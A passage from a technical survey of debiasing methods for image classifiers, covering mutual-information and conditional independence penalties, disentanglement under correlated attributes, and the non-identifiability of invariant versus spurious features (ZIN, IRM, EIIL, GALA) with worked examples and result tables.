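Most of the improvement came from the pseudo-labels. Adding the two-branch step to them raised accuracy on CelebA and Colored MNIST but lowered it on Waterbirds, from 85.57 to 83.28 percent, and on MetaShift, from 75.86 to 71.80. The paper's discussion mentions only the two gains. The step helped on all four datasets only when the auxiliary groupings were also used. Even then, it added less than a point on MetaShift and Colored MNIST, which is within the variation between runs. The gains of 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA are more convincing.

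Errors in the pseudo-labels may explain the losses. If the bias branch learns from labels that partly follow the class, its classifier will use class directions, and the projector will remove them from the class branch. A Waterbirds result supports this explanation, since the two-branch step reached 90.44 percent with true bias labels and no auxiliary groupings, about 7 points more than with the pseudo-labels. But there is no matching test of a single branch with true labels, so better labels might have helped that design just as much.

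The ablation also adds the second branch and the projection together, so it cannot separate their effects. Testing two branches without the projection would show whether the gain comes from removing directions. The number of prompts matters too. On MetaShift, D2CP scored 82.20 percent with ten prompts and 67.02 percent with fifteen, a far larger difference than the two-branch step made on any dataset.

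## Should the two sets of features be statistically independent?

D2CP removes only the directions that a linear classifier uses, so information about the bias can remain in other directions. A stricter approach penalises any statistical dependence between the intrinsic features z_i and the bias features z_b. But shape and colour are dependent in a biased training set, so even two branches that encoded them perfectly would have dependent features.

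### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is in bits, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent. It also equals H(X) − H(X | Y), the entropy of X minus its conditional entropy.

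Suppose there are two equally common shapes S and two equally common colours B, and that 95 percent of the training images have the usual colour for their shape. Each of the two aligned combinations then has a probability of 0.475 and each conflicting one 0.025, whereas all four would have 0.25 if shape and colour were independent. This gives

I(S; B) = 2 · 0.475 · log₂ 1.9 + 2 · 0.025 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.71 bits.

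If the intrinsic branch encodes exactly the shape and the bias branch exactly the colour, then z_i = S and z_b = B, and the two codes share 0.71 bits of information. Each code contains only what it should, but a penalty on I(z_i; z_b) still increases the loss because of this overlap.

The branches can remove the overlap only by losing correct information. Shape and colour together carry 1.29 bits. Independent codes share no information, so the information z_i contains about shape and the information z_b contains about colour add up to at most 1.29 bits. Perfect codes would total 2 bits, so the branches lose at least 0.71 bits between them, however the loss is split.

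Requiring independence can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose z_b still identifies the colour perfectly and the classifier predicts the shape from z_i alone. If the codes are independent, the prediction matches the colour's usual shape in exactly half of the images. It can be correct only in those images or in the 5 percent where shape and colour conflict, so its accuracy on the training set is at most 55 percent, compared with 100 percent for a classifier that uses the shape itself.

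Several debiasing methods nevertheless minimise unconditional mutual information. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) minimises it between a target code and a bias code, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* between the predicted class and the predicted bias. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) describes an earlier method, LNL, in similar terms. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) acknowledges that separating the features without harming performance is extremely difficult when the bias is strong.

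### Generative models trained on correlated attributes

The same conflict arises in variational autoencoders, the kind of model that Signal is Harder uses. Training pushes their codes towards a prior distribution in which the numbers are usually independent. A model that gave each of two correlated attributes its own number would therefore generate unusual combinations too often. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under its assumptions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of the training images only if its code mixes the attributes.

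Researchers trained 4,260 models on synthetic images, 2,880 of them without any labels, and measured how hard it was to separate two attributes in the code, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image. In one dataset, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. The average entanglement score for this pair, which is higher when the attributes are harder to separate, was 0.08 without a correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation became stronger. The median for the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The effect was smaller on two other datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. In strongly correlated models, one number in the code typically varied with both attributes, while another represented deviations from their usual combination.

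The same kind of prior works against separation in Signal is Harder, although its classification losses may counteract the mixing.

A little extra information helped considerably. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues corrected the learned codes by linear regression and reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single attribute often separated the attributes perfectly, even without labels for which attribute had changed. For coloured digits, such a pair would be the same handwritten 0 in two colours, which an ordinary biased dataset does not supply.

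### Conditioning on the attributes

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, found that minimising mutual information did harm even when they had labels for both attributes. They prefer conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), the average mutual information between X and Y among cases with the same value of Z. In their example, countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person. Wealth explains much of this link, so chocolate consumption and the number of laureates per person share less information among equally wealthy countries.

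For codes z₁ and z₂ that should represent attributes s₁ and s₂, the paper compares three objectives:

- Base minimises the errors in predicting s₁ from z₁ and s₂ from z₂.
- Base + MI adds I(z₁; z₂).
- Base + CMI adds I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂).

Perfect codes satisfy both conditional terms. Among images of the same shape, a code that contains only shape is constant, so it shares no information with the colour code.

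A linear example shows how the objectives differ. Two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, and the model sees a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results correspond to 0.1.)

| | Base | Base + MI | Base + CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of s₁ | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | x₁ |
| Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
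| Variance explained, no correlation | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |

Base uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁, which helps only while the attributes remain correlated. Base + MI subtracts part of x₂ to cancel a real correlation, and does worse on both correlated and uncorrelated data. Base + CMI scores one percentage point lower than Base on the correlated data, but its score doesn't drop when the correlation disappears.

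For photographs, Funke and colleagues estimated the dependence with a discriminator. They shuffled one code among images with the same value of an attribute. They then trained the discriminator to tell the original pairs of codes from the shuffled ones, while training the encoder to make this impossible. They tested the method on CelebA faces with a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling, so about 90 percent of the faces were either smiling men or unsmiling women. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group.

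| Group | Base | Base + MI | Base + CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling women (common) | 4 | 24 | 9 |
| Smiling men (common) | 5 | 28 | 9 |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33 | 11 | 19 |
| Unsmiling men (rare) | 49 | 26 | 25 |

The unconditional penalty mostly moved errors from the rare groups to the common ones. If all four groups are weighted equally, the average error is about 23 percent for Base, 22 percent for Base + MI and 15.5 percent for Base + CMI. If they are weighted by their share of the training data, the averages are about 8, 25 and 10 percent. Base + CMI also did best when only 5 percent of the labels were available, but it always needed some labels for both attributes.

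Conditioning on the class alone can also help if the bias is known. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) proves for a linear model that the best classifier's output is independent of the bias within each class but not overall. The experiment used 600 tiny images in which every cross was green and every square violet. Accuracy on unbiased images was 81.9 percent without a penalty, 58.3 percent with a penalty on unconditional mutual information and 84.0 percent with a penalty on conditional mutual information. When the penalty used HSIC, another measure of dependence, accuracy was 74.4 percent for the unconditional version and 84.6 percent for the conditional one.

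The benefit was smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where fur colour was the bias. The conditional HSIC penalty beat the unconditional one by 4.2 points when 90 percent of the cats and 10 percent of the dogs were dark. But it didn't beat plain training by more than 1.8 points at any level of bias, so conditioning mainly avoided the harm done by the unconditional penalty.

### A case where unconditional penalties worked

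*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used training sets in which two balanced attributes agreed in 95 percent of the images, as in the worked example. Both attributes had labels, and each had its own two-number code. The biases were line thickness in digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays and an artificial filter in eye scans. The table shows the AUC for the main attribute on test images in which the correlation was reversed.

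| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing only | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Estimated mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

Distance correlation compares the distances between images in one code with the distances between the same images in the other. In theory it is zero only if the codes are independent. It did much better after rebalancing, which repeats rare combinations until the attributes are no longer correlated. This fits the argument so far, because the codes can then be independent without losing correct information.

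The mutual information penalty did well even without rebalancing, probably because it never made the codes independent on the training images. On balanced test digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the digit group from one code with 90 percent accuracy and the thickness from the other with 100 percent. If the classifier were about as accurate on the training images, its two predictions would match on about 86 percent of them, whereas with independent codes they would match on half.

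The method also reduces only an estimated lower bound on mutual information, and Funke and colleagues point out that lowering such a bound does not guarantee lower mutual information. The penalty works because it falls short of its target, which makes it hard to rely on. The method also took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

### What class labels alone can enforce

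Without bias labels, a method can condition on the class but not on the bias. In the worked example, S is the class, so the method can use the penalty I(z_i; z_b | S). The table gives this penalty in bits for different codes, along with the unconditional penalty and the one that would require bias labels.

| z_i contains | z_b contains | I(z_i; z_b) | I(z_i; z_b \| S) | I(z_i; z_b \| B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
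| shape | colour | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| shape and colour | colour | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| shape | shape and colour | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| shape | shape | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| shape and colour | shape | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

Conditioning on the class correctly gives the perfect codes in the top row no penalty. It also penalises colour in the intrinsic code when the bias code contains colour too, by 0.29 bits, the conditional entropy H(B | S).

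But the penalty cannot detect class information in the bias code. If z_i = z_b = S, both codes are constant within each class, so they share no information there and the penalty is zero, even though the bias branch has learned the wrong attribute. This would also damage the sample weights in Learning from Failure (LfF) and disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), which depend on the bias branch failing on conflicting images.

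The bottom row shows a related gap. If the bias branch has learned only shape, the intrinsic branch can contain colour without penalty, because the bias code contains no information about colour. The penalty therefore works only if the bias branch has already found the bias.

Conditioning on B detects all three errors in the lower rows, but it requires bias labels. Pseudo-labels could replace them, but only if they contain information that the class labels don't. If they just repeated the class labels, I(z_i; z_b | B) would become I(z_i; z_b | S).

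The class-conditional penalty also weakens as the bias gets stronger. For leaked colour, it can be at most 0.29 bits at a conflict ratio of 5 percent, 0.08 at 1 percent and 0.05 at 0.5 percent. Without conflicting images it is always zero, because every image of a class has the same colour, so the intrinsic code can include that colour without penalty. Small batches add to the problem. In BFFHQ, only about one batch in three contains a conflicting face, so most batches contain no evidence of leaked gender.

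The results on cat and dog photographs are consistent with this. In the two training sets without any conflicting animals, the conditional penalty of Reimers and colleagues scored 61.5 and 61.6 percent, and plain training scored 62.7 and 61.2. The penalty did help on their crosses and squares, which also had no conflicting images, probably because they measured colour as a continuous quantity with random noise. The crosses were therefore different shades of green, and the penalty could discourage the network from using the shade.

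### Known and unknown biases in DISCO

When bias labels are available, a method can compare predictions with the bias itself instead of relying on a bias branch. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) does this by penalising I(F; B | Y), where F is the network's features, B the bias and Y the class. Estimating this term directly would mean subtracting one estimate from another, so the paper instead minimises I(F, Y; B), which equals I(Y; B) + I(F; B | Y). The network cannot change I(Y; B), so minimising the sum also minimises the conditional term.

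Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, apply a similar condition to the final prediction Ŷ. They minimise

prediction loss + λ · dCor(Ŷ, B | Y),

where dCor is the conditional distance correlation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. It detects nonlinear relationships and works for continuous biases such as the direction of the light. Computing it in the obvious way takes memory proportional to the cube of the batch size. One version of DISCO rearranges the calculation so that the square is enough.

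The theoretical justification for the method assumes a causal model in which the class helps produce the image. Under this model, predictions that are independent of the bias within each class are not affected by the spurious paths from class to prediction. The argument requires every value of the bias to occur in every class, so it too fails without conflicting samples.

On Waterbirds, the memory-saving version of DISCO scored 87.4 percent averaged over the classes, compared with 73.0 for plain training and 90.8 for a network trained on unbiased data. CIRCE, a competing conditional penalty, scored 89.4. On FairFace, where skin tone was the bias in predicting labelled sex, the better version of DISCO scored 86.0 percent and plain training scored 74.4. Kavak and colleagues chose the settings on unbiased validation images, so these results depended on bias information in both validation and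 training.

Kavak and colleagues also tested what happens when one bias is unobserved. In synthetic images of simple shapes, the network had to judge size while both horizontal and vertical position were biased. Penalising only horizontal position made predictions less sensitive to both positions, but penalising both worked better. They conclude that blocking every known bias is the best one can do. However, the penalty does not act on an unknown bias that is independent of the known one within each class, so the improvement for vertical position may depend on how the two positions are related in this dataset. Alavi's linear model also shows that removing one bias can increase errors caused by another.

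Researchers also disagree about where to impose the condition. Puli and colleagues argued in 2021 that a useful representation may have to retain the bias attribute. A network might need the brightness of the background, for example, to find the outline of a bird. Kavak and colleagues reply that their condition applies only to the prediction, so earlier layers can still encode the attribute. A penalty on z_i, by contrast, pushes brightness out of the intrinsic code even if the classifier would use it only to locate the bird.

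### Orthogonality and decorrelation

Orthogonality is easier to compute than independence, but it is a different property. Two vectors are orthogonal if they are at right angles. Suppose the intrinsic code is (s, 0) and the bias code is (0, b), where s stands for shape and b for colour. The codes are orthogonal in every image, even if s and b are always equal. An orthogonality constraint therefore allows correct codes to be correlated, but it can also allow leakage, since b could be a second copy of the shape.

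Methods impose orthogonality at different points. According to *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, HEX, like D2CP, uses a projection to make the intrinsic features orthogonal to the bias features. *CosFairNet* (2024) instead constrains the network's parameters, aligning the early layers of the debiased network with those of a biased network and making the later layers dissimilar. Different parameters can still produce the same information, because two networks can detect colour with quite different weights.

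Decorrelation penalises the covariance between the codes, which measures their linear relationship. In the worked example, if each shape and colour is written as −1 or 1, perfect codes have a covariance of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Reducing it to zero would destroy correct information, as with mutual information. Penalising covariance within each class avoids this problem, since it is zero for perfect codes, but misses nonlinear relationships. For example, if b is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its covariance with b² is zero even though b determines b².

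### Why feature swapping is different

Feature swapping creates independent pairs without requiring the two codes of a single image to be independent. In the worked example, the colour would match the shape in only half of DFA's swapped pairs. DFA trains its classifiers on these pairs, but its loss has no term for the dependence between z_i and z_b. Perfect codes can still have 0.71 bits of mutual information in the original images while the intrinsic classifier predicts every label correctly.

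Funke and colleagues also shuffle codes, but they train the encoder to make original and shuffled pairs indistinguishable. They shuffle only among images with the same attribute value, which avoids the drawback of full independence. Their penalty can detect colour in the intrinsic code, which swapping misses because each intrinsic code keeps its label. The two techniques could therefore complement each other, although Zhu and colleagues tested dependence losses only as a replacement for swapping.

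Swapping does assume that every shape can occur with every colour. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) calls this factorised support. It allows any correlation as long as every combination is possible, so a cow on sand can be rare but must be possible. The worked example satisfies this condition at a conflict ratio of 5 percent but not at zero.

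Roth and colleagues turn the condition into a loss. They form every recombination of the codes in a batch, measure the distance from each one to the nearest real pair, and minimise the largest distance. If z_i contains colour as well as shape, some recombinations pair "red" in z_i with "green" in z_b. No real image has this pairing, so the loss is high. By the same reasoning, the loss would detect every kind of leakage in the table above, without class or bias labels.

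The experiments support the idea for autoencoders on synthetic images, where adding the loss improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61 percent in relative terms. The loss would be harder to use on strongly biased datasets. At a conflict ratio of 0.5 percent, each of the two rare combinations makes up 0.25 percent of the images and is missing from about 85 percent of batches of 64. In those batches, the loss would penalise even perfect codes, because a legitimate combination would look impossible.

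*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) relies on the same assumption but decodes the recombined codes into images. A pretrained image generator then provides a training signal that favours realistic results. DFA never decodes its swapped features, so it has no comparable check on whether a combination makes sense. However, even a perfect check would not determine which code belongs in which branch, and neither does reconstruction.

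## Can unlabelled data reveal which feature is the bias?

Even if two branches separated shape from colour perfectly, someone would still have to choose between them. Lin, Tan and colleagues proved in *ZIN* (2022) that images and class labels alone cannot determine which one to keep. They describe two ways of generating a dataset, one where shape defines the class and one where colour does, that produce exactly the same training data.

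### Environments and invariance

An environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions, for instance in one country or with one camera. A feature is invariant if its relation to the class is the same in every environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine that cows stand on green pasture in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another. Pasture predicts cows in both countries, but not equally well, so it is not invariant. Lin and colleagues take the direct causes of the label as the invariant features and call the others spurious. The invariant features correspond to intrinsic attributes and the spurious ones to bias attributes.

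Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, needs to know which environment each image came from. It minimises

Σ_e ( R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1]² ),

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ gives the classifier's scores, and w rescales them. The derivative is zero if no rescaling would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose colour matches the class in 80 percent of images in one environment and 90 percent in the other. With two classes, the best score for colour is the log odds, ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first environment and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. No single score is best in both, so a classifier that uses colour incurs a penalty. If shape matches the class in 75 percent of images in both environments, its best score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in each, and a classifier that uses only shape incurs no penalty.

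Most datasets do not record environments. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the evidence of which patterns are stable.

### Two stories with the same data

In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, the label Y, the shape X₁ and the colour X₂ are each 0 or 1. Half of the images come from each of two environments, but the training set does not record which environment each image came from.

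In the first story, shape defines the class. The label matches the shape 75 percent of the time and is wrong otherwise. The colour depends on the label, matching it 80 percent of the time in the first environment and 90 percent in the second, or 85 percent overall.

In the second story, colour defines the class, and the label matches the colour 85 percent of the time in both environments. The shape then depends on the label, matching it 80 percent of the time in the first environment and 70 percent in the second, or 75 percent overall.

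In both stories, whether the shape matches the label is independent of whether the colour does, so the probabilities multiply:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | First story | Second story | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 · 0.85 | 0.85 · 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 · 0.15 | 0.15 · 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 · 0.85 | 0.85 · 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 · 0.15 | 0.15 · 0.25 | 0.0375 |

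The two labels are equally common in every row, so these four numbers describe the data completely. A method that uses only images and labels must therefore treat both stories alike. More images would not help, because they would only improve the estimates of the same four numbers.

But no classifier is right in both stories. Suppose the bias attribute matches the label in only 10 percent of new images. A rule based on shape then scores 75 percent in the first story, where colour is the bias, and 10 percent in the second, where shape is the bias. A rule based on colour scores 10 percent in the first and 85 percent in the second.

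Environment labels would break the tie, because the stories differ once the two halves of the data are apart:

| Share matching the label | First story, environments 1 and 2 | Second story, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
| Colour | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |

### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to any pooled distribution P(X, Y) with invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s, provided that P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. There is always another division into X_v′ and X_s′ that generates the same P(X, Y), and in which X_v′ includes some of the spurious features.

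The proof swaps the roles of the two sets. With one feature of each kind, the rules of probability allow

P(X_v) P(Y | X_v) P(X_s | Y, X_v) = P(X_s) P(Y | X_s) P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The left side describes a process that picks a shape, then a label based on the shape, then a colour. The right side describes one that picks a colour, then a label, then a shape. The proof turns the right side into a causal mechanism that draws a random number η between 0 and 1 and outputs the smallest label y for which P(Y ≤ y | X_s) is at least η. In the example, an image with colour 1 has the label 0 with probability 0.15, so the mechanism outputs 0 if η is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise. A second random number produces the shape in the same way. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one.

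The theorem also applies to the usual Colored MNIST, in which shape determines the class exactly and colour matches it 99 percent of the time. The alternative explanation is that colour defines the class, 1 percent of the labels are wrong, and someone picked each digit's shape to fit its label. People would reject this explanation because of what they know about handwriting, which the four-way counts don't include.

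### Exchanging shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested the two stories on images. For the first, they used CMNIST, a two-class set of coloured digits from the work on IRM, and for the second, they built MCOLOR. In both test sets, the bias attribute matches the class only 10 percent of the time. The oracle is a network trained on the intrinsic attribute alone.

| Method | Environments known | CMNIST (shape is intrinsic) | MCOLOR (colour is intrinsic) |
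|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Plain training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |

Plain training favours colour in both datasets because colour predicts the label with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the other feature. This preference is wrong on CMNIST but correct on MCOLOR.

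*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) creates the environment labels that IRM needs. It first trains a reference classifier in the ordinary way, then divides the training images into two environments so that IRM's penalty on this classifier is as large as possible. If the classifier uses only colour, the best division puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Finally, EIIL trains a new classifier that must be invariant across the two environments, which prevents it from relying on colour.

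On CMNIST, EIIL worked slightly better than using the real environments, probably because its ideal environments differ more sharply. Colour matches the label in every image in one and no image in the other, compared with 80 and 90 percent of images in the real environments. On MCOLOR, EIIL discarded the attribute that defined the class.

LfF also treats the feature that a network learns first as the bias, so it should favour shape in both datasets, but its scores suggest that it relied mainly on colour. Wrong labels are a likely reason, since they also hurt LfF in Ahn and Yun's tests. LfF should emphasise the CMNIST images whose colour conflicts with the label, but in a quarter of these the shape conflicts with the label too.

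Only IRM came close to the oracle on both datasets, and only IRM had information that distinguished them.

### Separating attributes and choosing between them

An earlier theorem concerns a different step, learning to give each attribute its own number from images alone, without even class labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model cannot do this in general. For any code of two or more independent numbers, infinitely many other codes have the same distribution but make each number depend on all the original ones.

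For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. If z₁ is size and z₂ is brightness, each new variable mixes size and brightness. A decoder can undo the mixing and produce the same images, so we cannot tell from the images which pair of variables is right.

Locatello and colleagues study whether a code mixes the attributes. In the example of Lin and colleagues, shape and colour are already separate and the class labels are available, but the method still cannot determine which attribute to use, so even perfect separation would not solve this second problem.

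Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels for the attributes. They leave open that separation may work in practice, since real data may have structure that a model can exploit, but they ask researchers to state the assumptions their methods rely on.

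### The same problem in graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found the same ambiguity in graphs made of two pieces, one intrinsic and one spurious. Suppose the intrinsic piece disagrees with the label 20 percent of the time in each of two environments, while the spurious piece disagrees 10 percent of the time in one and 30 percent in the other. In the pooled data both pieces disagree with the label 20 percent of the time, and exchanging them leaves the data statistically unchanged.

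They also show that feature swapping can make the intrinsic piece less predictive if a method confuses it with the spurious piece. Some graph methods create new samples by joining the supposedly intrinsic piece of one graph to the supposedly spurious piece of another, and keep the label of the first. If the roles are reversed, the real intrinsic piece comes from a random graph, and with two equally common classes it matches the label only half the time. In their example, its agreement with the label falls from 75 to 50 percent, while the spurious piece still agrees 85 percent of the time. Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA) carries the same risk, because if its intrinsic branch has learned colour, swapping makes shape look useless for predicting the label.

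Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable:

- Variation sufficiency: the relation between each spurious piece and the label changes between at least two training environments, while that of the intrinsic piece does not.
- Variation consistency: one of the two pieces has the stronger correlation with the label, and it is the same one in every environment.

They write that the second assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but both stories satisfy it. Colour is the better predictor in every environment of the first story (80 and 90 percent against 75) and of the second (85 percent against 80 and 70). Both stories also satisfy the first assumption, so the two assumptions together cannot distinguish them. The theorem behind their method, GALA, also requires that the training graphs fall into two sets whose spurious pieces share no information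 within a class.

GALA trains an assistant network normally, splits the graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly, and looks for the subgraph that is most similar across the two sets within each class. CIGA, an earlier method, looks for the most similar subgraph within each class without splitting the graphs. The table gives accuracy for three-class graph classification.

| Strength of intrinsic piece | Strength of spurious piece | Plain training | DisC | CIGA | GALA |
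|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.33 | 60.47 | 84.03 | 84.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.65 | 54.29 | 83.21 | 83.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.37 | 45.06 | 57.87 | 76.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.73 | 39.42 | 43.62 | 72.50 |

GALA did well whichever piece was stronger, which is a real advance over CIGA. But no two datasets in the table differ only in which piece plays which role. Testing the ambiguity would require comparing strengths of 0.7 and 0.9 with the roles of the same two pieces swapped, as Lin and colleagues did with shape and colour.

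### Assumptions that take the place of labels

Debiasing methods that don't use bias labels still work on many datasets because they add an assumption that rules out one of the two explanations. They fail when that explanation is correct.

LfF, DFA and EIIL assume that the bias is easier to learn than the class. This excludes MCOLOR and any other task with a simple class and a complicated bias. It is plausible when the class depends on fine detail and the bias is a colour, a texture or a background, and the experiments that exchange class and bias support it in such cases. Creager and colleagues found its limits by changing the share of wrong labels in CMNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label:

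- With more than 20 percent wrong labels, colour was the better predictor, and EIIL matched or beat IRM.
- Between 10 and 20 percent, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than plain training.
- Below 10 percent, shape was the better predictor. Plain training did well, and EIIL failed because its reference classifier had learned shape.

EIIL did well throughout when a hand-coded rule based on colour replaced the reference classifier. EIIL is therefore riskiest when the bias is mild, because it can then damage a classifier that had little wrong with it.

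DeNetDM assumes that the bias has a lower rank than the class. This assumption also excludes MCOLOR, because colour has the lower rank whichever attribute defines the class. The assumption fits a uniform tint or a single kind of corruption better than a bias that takes many forms, such as the landscapes behind birds.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) assumes that the bias is strong. It treats an image as conflicting if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. If the bias is strong enough, this separates conflicting images from the rest without bias labels. If the bias is weak, some classes have no such images, and the method doesn't correct those classes. A strong intrinsic attribute with many wrong labels would produce the same pattern, so this assumption also can't establish whether the strong feature is the bias or the intrinsic attribute.

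Other methods use concepts that people can name. *UNMASK* (2026) describes features of a text by true-or-false rules and uses them to build balanced training groups without human annotation. Names can add knowledge that the training data lack. For example, anyone who knows what "old" means knows that being a man is not part of it. This approach does not cover biases that have no name or that the concept model cannot detect, and it is plausible when people agree on what defines the class.

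But a method has to use that knowledge when it chooses the bias. BiasEdit and D2CP instead choose it by how strongly a concept is associated with the class, so both would choose colour on MCOLOR if their concept models detected it.

### Information that restores the answer

Instead of adding an assumption about the bias, Lin and colleagues add information about each sample, such as when or where someone recorded it. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that uses this auxiliary variable Z to assign samples to K environments. It minimises

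R + λ · Σ_k (R_k − R_k*),

where R is the average loss of a shared classifier, R_k is its loss in environment k, and R_k* is the loss of a classifier trained for that environment alone. The function ρ tries to make the penalty large, and the feature extractor tries to make it small by using only stable features.

ZIN identifies the invariant features if Z meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

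1. Z must not reveal anything about the label beyond what the invariant features reveal: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ.
2. Z must expose every spurious feature. For each one, X_s^k, there must be a ρ and a constant C > 0 with H(Y | X_s^k) − H(Y | X_s^k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C.

In the first story, let Z be the environment. Shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not one knows Z, so the first condition holds. Colour leaves 0.610 bits in the pooled data and an average of 0.595 bits within the environments, so the second condition holds too. However, the difference is only 0.014 bits, so a method would need many images to detect it.

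Both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, ZIN drops some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones. This rules out computing Z from the training images and their labels. If ρ could depend on Y, it could put each class in its own environment, and even the invariant features would look unstable. Assigning every sample freely, as EIIL does, also allows the environments to depend on Y.

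A synthetic experiment tested the conditions. Each sample had a position on a map, and the strength of the bias changed from north to south but not from east to west. The invariant feature predicted the label correctly 80 percent of the time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

| Auxiliary variable | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | holds | holds | 77.25 |
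| North–south position | holds | holds | 77.21 |
| East–west position | holds | fails | 16.84 |
| Input features | fails | holds | 25.99 |
| Input features and label | fails | holds | 58.85 |

Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA to predict whether a person was smiling, with gender as the bias. Plain training had a worst accuracy of 47.58 percent, and EIIL had 50.48. ZIN used auxiliary annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses, and reached 47.62 percent with one annotation, 63.47 with four and 67.27 with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.03. More auxiliary information helped considerably, but in this case it came from people annotating every face.

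Readily available information can break the first condition. In identifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN scored 66.06 percent on a new continent when it used location, but 62.50 percent when it used climate, which helps determine what grows in a place. EIIL scored 64.79 percent without either. Choosing Z therefore requires knowing how the data arose, and Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions.

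### Attempts to weaken the conditions

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a later method that finds its own auxiliary variable among the attributes that are independent of the class, provided the data meet certain conditions. Neither of the two stories has such an attribute, because shape and colour are both related to the label. TIVA would need a third attribute, perhaps stroke thickness, with which the strength of the bias happened to vary.

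*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) uses auxiliary labels and partly answers the objection about verification, because one can test whether the labels contain enough information. The test requires knowing how many factors there are.

Environment labels allow stronger results, including a kind of guarantee that two-branch methods lack. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) proves that a generative model can use these labels to recover an intrinsic block and a bias block, each up to an invertible transformation. The intrinsic block consists of the numbers whose distribution within each class stays the same across environments.

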